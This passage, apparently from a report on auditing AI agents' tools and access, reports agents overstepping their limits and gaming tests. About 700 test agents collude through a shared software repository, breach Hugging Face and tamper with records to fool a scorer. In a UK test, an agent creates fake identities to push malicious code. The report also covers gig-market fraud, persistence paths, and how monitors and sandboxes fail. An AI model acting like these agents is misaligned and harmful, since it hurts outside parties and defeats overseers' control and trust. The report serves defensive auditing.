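|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attend job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account |
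| Help with login codes | 1 | $60 | Assist with a one-time passcode |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price across all the listings was $25 per worker, so most kinds of abuse cost less than an ordinary task.

Mehta and Deshkumar report that they agreed closely on which listings were relevant to security, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The figure looks too high, because they also report 24 disagreements among 303 listings, which would limit kappa to about 0.84. If each coder marked about a sixth of the listings as relevant, kappa would be nearer 0.7. That is still reasonable agreement, but it doesn't show that the coders judged the posters' purposes correctly, since someone who asks for a library's opening hours may just want to visit.

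Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which look for signs such as requests to open accounts or to continue the conversation on another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers counted only one as a false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, since the researchers wrote them after reading the same 303 listings they tested them on. It is unclear how the other 51 flagged listings relate to the six classes, which contain only 35 listings.

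The study covers one site on one day, and more than half of the listings date from the site's launch week. It does not prove that any poster was an autonomous agent, because a person can use an API key too. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, but a person could have used a simple script to do that. Abuse of this kind is older than AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research which found that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse.

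The site also provided less physical work than its name suggests. Only 14 listings required a worker to be in a particular location, and posters had filled less than 3% of the roughly 12,000 openings. *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. But an auditor should care more about the supply of workers than the shortage of paying customers, and workers were plentiful, with a median of 29 applications per listing.

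### Why an agent gains more than a criminal does

A marketplace like this saves a human criminal some effort and distances them from the crime, but it lets an agent, which has no body, act in the physical world. An agent can also use workers' identities. Several of the listings offered people money to open accounts or pass identity checks, which an agent cannot pass by itself even if it has plenty of money. For a power-seeking agent, access to these identities may be more useful than any physical errand.

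The workers are unlikely to know whom they are helping. The site's records described the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including every one that came through a programmatic channel. Workers see only the instructions for their own task, not the plan it belongs to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) gives an example of five lawful errands, including renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event, that together prepare a terrorist attack. A worker who ran only one of these errands would have no reason to suspect anything.

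Krook summarised this argument in a forum post, *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, and one reader objected that an agent could hardly keep its workers ignorant without first reasoning about why it needed to deceive them. If so, someone monitoring the agent's reasoning might notice. But an agent does not need to plan to deceive workers to leave them uninformed, because dividing a job into small tasks and telling each person only what they need to know is also the normal way to run a project.

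### Robots and automated laboratories

Agents have become much better at operating machines. In August 2025 Anthropic asked employees who were not roboticists to get a commercially available robot dog to perform tasks, and gave one team help from its model Claude Opus 4.1. The model could not connect to the robot on its own. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, returned to the experiment ten months later. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 4.7 was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team.

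The largest laboratory demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, where robots run experiments that customers order through software. GPT-5 designed each batch of experiments, the robots ran it, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. In six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. People still had to handle the chemicals and help improve the procedures.

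Other laboratories also rely on people when something goes wrong. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials overnight. If a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops, and a graduate student gets an alert, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

Delley, Coller and colleagues at Google gave an agent control of a robot that moves liquids between containers (*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, 2026). Software simulates every step before the robot may carry it out. In one trial, the agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the agent used seven. In another, the agent saw that its dilutions were wrong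 and blamed poor mixing. A person watching the video found that the underlying fault was the tips working too close to the bottom of the wells and sometimes pressing against it.

The checks at Google and OpenAI test whether the equipment can carry out an experiment, and Google's also test for collisions and unsafe chemical mixtures. Neither is designed to determine why the agent wants the experiment, so a misaligned agent could pass both by ordering a feasible experiment for its own purposes.

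AI agents may soon be able to operate more machines. Connecting equipment in a laboratory or factory usually takes weeks or months of specialist work. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a limited trial of a shared standard that lets agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other devices. If the standard spreads, operators will be able to connect an agent to a new machine almost as easily as to a new software tool, and reviewers may have less time to consider each machine.

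Tau Robotics, a company in California, rents out humanoid robots for $30 an hour. Broderick (2026), in *A startup in California is renting out humanoid robots*, reports that they can vacuum floors and take out the rubbish. But De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reports that a customer found a person controlling the robot remotely, so an agent that rented one would still be hiring a person to do the work.

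A connected machine cannot refuse an order, but it can perform only a limited range of actions, usually in one room. An auditor can review those actions and ask which would help a misaligned agent. A hired person can do almost anything and can also refuse, though refusing depends on understanding what the task is for. For now, an agent that wants to do something new outside a room equipped with connected machines will nearly always need a person willing to do it.

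### Staff who already take instructions

An agent may not need to hire anyone if its operator's employees act on its messages. The graduate student at the A-Lab responds to alerts because that is part of the job. If an agent could write such alerts, it could get staff to move samples or restart machines without persuading them. When auditors list an agent's tools, they should therefore also list the people who routinely act on its requests.

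An agent could also extend its physical reach through persuasion, although the evidence here is weak. Krook describes an English case in which a mentally ill man told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, and the chatbot encouraged him. The judge found that he went ahead partly because of this encouragement. But the man was already intent on the plan, so we can infer little from the case about whether an agent could talk a sensible laboratory technician into something improper.

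### Beer, a courier and a laboratory run

Physical reach by itself is not a sign of danger, since agents have used it for innocent errands. Semafor reported in February 2026 that an agent helping to run a convention had noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. On RentAHuman, an agent called Clawdia asked for someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. GPT-5 ordered thousands of chemical reactions from Ginkgo's robots.

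The beer is the easiest case. It served the agent's task, the organisers could see it arrive, and their guests presumably drank it. An auditor would still want to know whether the agent was able to order only refreshments or anything a person can carry.

Mehta and Deshkumar both marked the Barcelona soft drink delivery as relevant to security, a label that makes more sense as a judgement about couriers in general than about that one delivery. A courier who collects a sealed parcel knows the address but not the contents, and can leave something useful at the destination, such as a phone or a small computer. The same service could therefore be trivial or very valuable to a misaligned agent, depending on what the agent is allowed to send and to whom.

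A laboratory run can also leave behind a product that only a specialist may be able to identify. OpenAI acknowledges that its results may have implications for biosecurity, the prevention of harm from dangerous organisms and toxins. Someone who understands the order should therefore approve it before the robots start, even if the software has confirmed that it will run.

If every errand is innocent on its own, the auditor has to look at what each one leaves behind, what else the agent could have ordered in the same way, and who knows the purpose. It helps to ask the operator to explain each errand from its records. A convention organiser can easily explain a beer order, but might struggle to explain why the agent also rented a storage unit. Some harm arises only from a combination of errands, and the people running the errands cannot see it.

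### When no worker knows the purpose

Criminal law has long dealt with people who do harm without knowing it. Krook explains that English law calls such a person an innocent agent and holds whoever used them responsible. In one old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

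This rule passes responsibility to whoever arranged the act, which does not work if an AI agent arranged it, because the agent is not a legal person and the law does not recognise it as capable of criminal intent. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires freelancers to run it. There may be nobody to convict, because the user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the freelancers may not have known about it.

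American law seems to leave a similar gap. According to Just Security, a law and policy website, prosecutors must show that someone participated deliberately, not just carelessly, to convict them of conspiracy or of aiding another person's crime.

The gap in liability is narrower than it may sound. A user who intends a crime is liable even if agents and hired workers carry it out. Workers who suspect something and deliberately avoid asking may also be liable. Victims can sue for negligence, though they would have to show the harm was foreseeable. The hardest case is the one an auditor assumes, in which an agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it.

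Krook rejects punishing agents, partly because a user could start a new copy that commits the same crime. He proposes instead that where the risks are common knowledge, users and workers should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He compares a user to the keeper of a dangerous animal. Under a British law of 1971, a keeper who knows that an animal is dangerous can be liable for the harm it does even if the keeper was not careless. Krook concedes that a user might escape such a rule if the agent had never misbehaved before.

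Strict liability seems unfair to workers who see only their own task and cannot tell whether a machine posted it. Operators can prevent the harm more easily, because their payment records can link errands that an agent has spread over several websites. Mehta and Deshkumar recommend requiring human approval for hires that exceed a set price or number of workers, or that fall into risky categories. A price limit alone would miss a lot, since most of the abusive listings they found were cheap. If a person had to approve every hire and record its purpose, a court would at least have someone to question about the errand.

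## Shared systems and the 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, while they were supposed to be taking a security test. The incident is a useful check on asking what an agent would want from its infrastructure, because outside investigators later studied the agents' own reasoning, which provides evidence of what they wanted. The agents also organised the attack through equipment that few reviewers would have worried about.

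### A store for software

The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill. Each agent gets a program with a specified weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, with some safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

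Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal repository of software packages. The repository was partly a safety measure, since agents that used it did not have to fetch packages from the internet. But agents could also use it to leave things for one another. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages.

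Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents had joined in by 13 July and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login keys that people had left exposed online, and shared them. According to OpenAI, by 13 July the agents had gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many agents stopped running, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

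### What the agents were after

The agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records from other runs that would show them. They had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. On an impossible task, no honest record could pass such a check. The attack at first looked like an attempt to steal answers, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. But within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

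Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack. These agents joined during the hour when recruitment peaked, and each could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login keys | 66 |
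| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out work that another agent assigned | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 as mainly trying to find solutions or records. The categories don't include money or survival.

The agents feared a check that OpenAI had not set up, and they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. An auditor who assumes an agent wants a high score therefore has to consider both how the scoring works and what the agent might believe about it, including anything it can read in published papers.

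Of the three motives an auditor might assume, score-seeking fits best, but it does not explain everything. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, to help the others learn about the scorer. One agreed to such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours, and another agent pressed it to go ahead because the result would save "hundreds". Some of these volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Other agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own task.

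This weakens the reassuring argument that two copies of a model with separate tasks may have no interest in each other's success. OpenAI suggests that the habit of collaborating came from training. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and some of them learned to collaborate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off. Auditors should therefore consider what a group of agents would want, even if each one has a separate job.

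The agents often recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part for that reason. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human. None did, and some saw no way to report the problem.

### Contact as an affordance

Agents may be able to contact each other through any system that one can change and another can read, whatever the system is for. An ordinary inventory will probably leave out this affordance, because it lists one agent's tools at a time and contact depends on several agents having access to the same system.

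Least privilege, which limits each agent to the permissions its task requires, would not have removed the message board either. Wijk and colleagues note that agents could post messages with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, and that the repository software was not designed to keep its users apart. To prevent this, OpenAI would probably have had to give each run its own store, or one that no agent could alter.

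The board gave the agents a memory that outlasted any single run. The agent that started the board later passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the main organiser and sent out hundreds of assignments. The investigators traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received assignments that led back to the newcomer. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, pausing shared work and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

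The coordination was often clumsy. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. The agents could also restrain one another. One found that it could send email from a system they had broken into, and asked on the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent dropped it. But this was one decision, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace joined in.

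Material that agents left in the repository remained useful after most of them had stopped. According to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found some of it on 19 July and used it to regain administrator access to the repository. The earlier agents' work had therefore helped agents they had never been in contact with.

### The investigation and OpenAI's account

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

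Nobody could read that much in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation". The investigators say that these agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators did not notice the agents lying, but are not confident that they would have.

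The reasons in the table come from this process, and the investigators had no time to check the labels in detail, so the difference between 97 and 89 means little. The broader finding that the agents wanted to fool the scorer has better support, because it is also based on their messages to one another and the fact that they could already produce the flags.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July, but in practice mostly the last week. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing apart from the gaps they point out.

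OpenAI's own account, published the same day, describes the motive differently, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". METR and Redwood Research told Forlini, for *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the scorer that they had earned their flags. The accounts overlap, since most of the agents in the sample also wanted solutions or records. But the investigators' version is more convincing, because an agent that can already produce every flag has little use for the solutions.

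The accounts also differ on how successfully the agents tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found altered records in about 7% of their transcripts, and the alterations were all small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators differ from those logs, but neither report establishes whether they do. According to both reports, the agents were mostly trying to deceive automated graders and showed little sign of trying to deceive people.

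OpenAI's account gives more detail about why agents used the board. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. OpenAI found that probing the environment for unintended tools had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

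### An audit before the attack

If an auditor had examined this test environment before any agent left a note in the repository, the findings would have depended heavily on what motive the auditor assumed an agent would have.

| Assumed motive | What the auditor would look for first | Likely rank of the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term power | Money, computing power, ways to restart | Low, unless the auditor asks what outlasts a run |
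| High score from the grader | The scorer, the answers, descriptions of the scoring | High if the auditor counts contact with other test-takers, otherwise middling |
| Finishing the task at any cost | Whatever a blocked agent could still reach | High |

A store of software packages has little obvious value to an agent seeking long-term power, because it provides no money and cannot restart an agent that has stopped. An auditor who looked mainly for money and servers could reasonably have ranked it near the bottom of the list. The auditor would have ranked it higher only if they had also considered that an agent could leave notes there for later runs.

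An auditor who assumes that the agent wants a high score would look at the scorer, where most of the agents' effort went. That assumption would not lead the auditor straight to the repository, because the repository contained neither answers nor details of the scoring. The auditor would also have to ask who else was taking the test and whether they shared any equipment.

The assumption that an agent will do anything to finish its task might have worked best, although it explains the later attack less well. An auditor who starts from this assumption goes through the tasks and asks what could block each one. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. A blocked agent will try whatever it can reach, and these agents could reach very little besides the repository. OpenAI's records show the same pattern during training in May. One agent needed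 online files for a spreadsheet task, had no internet access, and tried to get out through the repository. Another needed a missing protein database and left a note, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

The agents' shared login already let them leave notes like this, so they did not need to exploit a flaw. OpenAI says its network controls were meant to address risks such as unauthorised outgoing traffic, forbidden destinations and poor visibility of what a model did online. It does not list messages between agents. A review based on the listed risks would have examined how data could get out of the environment, but might not have considered what one agent could leave for the next.

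### Hindsight

Designing an audit that would have caught an incident is easy once the details are public. Anyone who now lists what a score-seeking agent wants will include contact with other agents, partly because of this attack, so its presence on the list is little evidence that the method would have predicted the attack. An auditor in the spring would also have had many other shared systems to consider and no way of knowing which one mattered. Ranking them all high would have flagged the repository, but also many harmless systems. Even the motive looked different in July, and an auditor who drew a lesson then would have concentrated on protecting answer keys.

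Closing one channel might not have been enough, because the agents also passed files through other services, including Hugging Face's own datasets. But the investigators believe that these other services carried only a small share of the messages.

OpenAI had less excuse for missing the problem from late June onwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the repository as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents crashed the repository, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and fixed the flaws involved. Testing resumed on 7 July, and about a day later agents were leaving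 one another messages again.

The repairs had removed particular weaknesses, but separate runs still shared the store. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize the significance of the messages. The message board already existed by then, so the responders needed only a reason to treat it as important. They would have had one if an audit had listed contact between agents as something a misaligned agent would want.

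Cotra told Axios that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months and will search hard for holes. Her objection also applies to an infrastructure audit, which can only rank routes that someone has thought of. It is a good reason to work on agents' motives as well. But the agents found contact so useful that removing it would probably have slowed them down a lot, even with the same aims.

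### Fake accounts in a British test

Later the same month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while testing seven models on simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, so no agent had to break out of the test environment. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

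In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that people's vigilance narrowly prevented it in several cases.

AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI also cautions that the events were few, mostly came from one sustained effort by one agent, and happened with safeguards off.

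It was unclear at first whether the agent knew its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An operator therefore can't rely on an agent's ability to tell what is real to limit how it uses an account. AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

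An auditor can learn more from the accounts than from the malicious code. Open-source projects depend on people checking one another's work, and several accounts can make one agent look like several people who agree. The agent had no legal identity, but it could create accounts that looked like people's. They would have been of little use if the maintainer had required contributors to prove who they were, but public projects seldom do.

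Accounts can also outlast the agent that opens them. One agent in the test posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and left instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, much as OpenAI had provided its repository for installing software. Both arrangements also let an agent leave something useful for the next one. In AISI's test, the agents did this on a public website, so separating their sandboxes could not have stopped them.

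## Ranking what a tool gives, alone and in combination

The store of software packages that OpenAI gave its agents was of little use to any one agent until others could write to it too. Similarly, one fake account does little for an agent, but several can look like a crowd. An auditor who ranks an agent's resources one at a time will therefore get some of them badly wrong. Ranking them individually is still the sensible place to start, because there are far fewer resources than combinations.

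### Criteria for a single item

No standard list of criteria exists, but the evidence on payments, computing power and hired workers suggests six things to ask about:

- What the agent can convert it into. Access to a cloud provider ranks high because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, a system that has it may be able to create new computing resources.
- Whether anyone can undo its effects. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, gives cryptocurrency transfers as an example of a tool that can do immediate and irreversible damage.
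- Whether the operator can withdraw it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes lasting memory from lasting permission, such as a login key that still works after the session that needed it, and treats the permission as a different kind of risk.
- Whether anyone can trace its use. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, tells reviewers to find out under whose identity an agent acts. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records point to the employee.
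- How it scales with copies. A thousand agents that can all read the same price list know no more than one does, but if each can open a free cloud trial, they have a thousand machines.
- What it adds to what the agent could get anyway. A search tool is worth little to an agent that already has a web browser.

Most published scoring schemes use only one or two of the criteria. *Recursive Governance* (2026) weights each tool by whether it can change anything and whether the change is reversible. Reading internal data scores 0.5, reading an outside source 1, a reversible change 2.5 and an irreversible one, such as a wire transfer, 5. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and warns that the score is neither a probability nor an estimate of loss. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) labels each tool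 low, medium or high risk, and hides the riskier ones from the agent until it has the required authorisation.

Adding up such scores can mislead. *Recursive Governance* points out that an agent with dozens of harmless tools can score as riskier than one with a few dangerous ones. By its weights, 24 tools that only read internal data total 12, while two that can wire money total 10. A sum also misses cases where two tools are harmless alone but dangerous together.

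The same problem affects measurements of what agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) had a model rate nearly a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that it had to analyse each call in isolation and could not see how calls combined. One group of calls, routine monitoring during "heartbeat" checks, scored 1.1 out of 10 for risk. That score is fair for the monitoring itself, but in a program such as OpenClaw the heartbeat also wakes the agent up.

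### Harm paths

A harm path is a set of affordances that together suffice for a specified harmful outcome. The paths worth listing are minimal, meaning that they no longer work if any affordance is removed. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives the smallest possible example. One agent has u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden result requires both. Each agent is safe alone, but an agent with both is not. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is simple and the observation old, but the example shows that checking tools separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the whole set is safe.

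*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three capabilities that an agent must have for an outsider to steal data through it. A misaligned agent needs only two of them to steal the data itself, access to private data and a way to communicate externally.

The auditor can put numbers on this. Let v(X) measure how well an agent with the set of affordances X can bring about the harmful outcome. In the simplest version, v(X) is 1 if X contains a harm path and 0 if it doesn't. The marginal value of adding an affordance a to X is then

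v(X with a) − v(X).

This is the last of the six criteria in mathematical form, and the answer for a given tool depends on what the agent already has. In Spera's example, u₁ adds 0 for an agent that has nothing else and 1 for an agent that already has u₂.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried to measure how common such combinations are. They took 1,520 "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) from a public registry called ClawHub. A scanner passed 651 individually, which make 211,575 pairs. It flagged 22% of the pairs as having a dangerous combination of abilities, most often one skill that reads files and another that sends data out. But when a person checked 200 of the flagged combinations with help from two AI models, the results implied that only about 18% of all flagged combinations were real risks. Even this figure is uncertain, because the reviewer could see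 the models' verdicts and never overruled them when they agreed, so the check may not have been fully independent.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested agents with pairs of skills, where one skill found possible targets and the other could act on them. Harm occurred in at most 1.4% of trials on average when an agent had only one of the skills, but in about 35% when it had both. With both skills, the rate was above 90% for one model and much lower for some others.

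Wang and colleagues also found that the model matters a lot. When they asked six models directly for a harmful action, the models complied in 17 of 18 trials with no skills installed, but in only 11 of 18 with a flagged pair. A combination of skills determines what an agent can reach, but is much weaker evidence of whether the agent will use it.

### Attack trees

Attack trees are a standard way for security engineers to look for harm paths. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) recommends writing the attacker's goal at the top of a page and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaking each of those down further. Some branches are alternatives (OR), while others are steps that are all required (AND). A burglar can open a safe by picking the lock OR cutting through the door OR learning the combination. One way to learn the combination is to get the owner to say it AND listen in.

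The analyst then gives each item at the bottom a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR branch costs as much as its cheapest option, and an AND branch costs the sum of its steps. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way to open the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Paying that person better might raise the bribe to $80,000, but opening the safe would then cost only $60,000, because the burglar would switch to threats.

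Schneier says that each goal needs its own tree, and that the analyst must know the attacker. An analyst worried about bored students, for example, can usually ignore bribery. The values in the tree change differently for a misaligned agent, which can use anything its own login opens with almost no effort but may find anything that requires a body or a legal identity harder than a burglar would.

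### An invented purchasing agent

The following example is invented. A company has an agent that buys office supplies, and has given it four things: email (E), a payment card (P), a job scheduler (S) and the right to create virtual machines (V), which are rented computers that exist as software. The auditor wants to know whether the agent could keep running after the company had stopped it, and finds two harm paths:

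- V and S. The agent creates a virtual machine and schedules a job that starts it there.
- P, E and S. The agent rents a server from a hosting company with the card, confirms the new account by email, and schedules a job that starts it there.

As an attack tree, this is an OR node with two AND nodes under it. No single affordance is enough, so each scores 0, and a reviewer who checks them one by one passes all four. Checking pairs, as Wang and colleagues did, would catch V and S but miss the path through the rented server, which needs three affordances.

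The Shapley value ranks the affordances by averaging each one's marginal value over every order in which the agent could receive the four. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes this game theory measure as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The agent can receive the four affordances in 24 orders, and in each order exactly one of them completes a harm path.

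| Affordance | When it completes a harm path | Orders out of 24 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler (S) | After V, or after both P and E | 14 | 7/12 |
| Virtual machines (V) | After S, unless P and E have both arrived too | 6 | 1/4 |
| Payment card (P) | After E and S, but before V | 2 | 1/12 |
| Email (E) | After P and S, but before V | 2 | 1/12 |

The values add up to 1, the value of all four affordances together. The scheduled job scores highest, though it is the most ordinary of the four. Under *Recursive Governance*, the card would probably score highest instead, because payments are hard to reverse and a scheduled job is easy to delete.

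However, the Shapley value does not tell the company what to remove. Removing S blocks both paths, but removing V alone, despite its value of 1/4, still leaves the agent able to rent a server. To block both paths while keeping the scheduler, the company would have to remove V and either P or E. The value also understates how much the scheduler matters. Neither path works without S, yet it gets only 7/12 of the credit because the other tools in each path share the credit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) mention this tendency to give necessary factors too little credit in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. An auditor should therefore use the Shapley value to decide what to examine first, and the list of paths to decide what to remove.

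The calculation also grows quickly with the number of affordances, from 16 sets for four affordances to more than a billion for 30. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies the same mathematics to agents' tools and estimates the values from a random sample of orders.

### Adding likelihoods

Few harm paths are certain to work. Suppose the path through the virtual machine has a 0.5 chance of success, the path through the rented server has a 0.2 chance, and the agent takes the better one available. Its chance of staying on is then 0.5. Removing V reduces that to 0.2, because the agent falls back on renting a server. Removing S reduces it to 0. Removing only the card or only the email leaves it at 0.5.

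The Shapley values become about 0.27 for S, 0.20 for V and 0.02 each for P and E. The virtual machines are now nearly as important as the scheduler, because they provide the path more likely to work.

The agent's chances are better if it can try both paths. Murray and colleagues give the usual formula for two independent alternatives, which here comes to 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. But these paths are not independent, because both use the scheduler. A fault there would stop both, so the true figure would probably be lower.

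These are the chances of success if the agent tries. An auditor who only wants a ranking can often leave out the chance that it tries. If that chance is the same for every path, it scales all the values equally and doesn't change their order. But the chance may differ between paths, since an agent might be more willing to use a tool it already has than to open an account in someone else's name.

The chance that an agent breaks a rule also depends on more than its tools. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran five models through 1,200 simulated office tasks, none of which required breaking a rule. Agents broke the rules in 55% of runs when they had lost track of their limits and a forbidden action was available. When they could still see their limits, they mostly left the forbidden action alone. There were no violations when no forbidden action was available, but this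 follows from the definition, because only an unauthorised action that took effect counted as a violation. These agents had ordinary tasks and no hidden aims, so the figures may not carry over to a misaligned agent, which could know its limits and ignore them.

### Adding usefulness

A company gives an agent tools because they are useful, so the auditor also has to ask how much removing each one would hurt the agent's work. *AgentSHAP* uses Shapley values to estimate how much each tool contributes to an agent's answers. An auditor could calculate each tool's Shapley value for the task and for the harm, and look for tools that contribute much more to the harm.

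If the purchasing agent needs only email and the card for its task, removing the scheduler and the virtual machines blocks both known harm paths without interfering with that task. Least privilege would lead to the same removals, but the company can also use the harm paths to decide which tool to remove first if it can remove only one today.

It is harder if the agent has to check the stock every night and so needs the scheduler. Removing V still reduces the risk from 0.5 to 0.2, but the task now requires everything on the remaining path. The company could narrow one of these things, for example by limiting the card to approved suppliers so that the agent cannot pay a hosting company. In the calculation, this has the same effect on the path as removing the card, but the agent can still buy paper.

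### How easily the ranking changes

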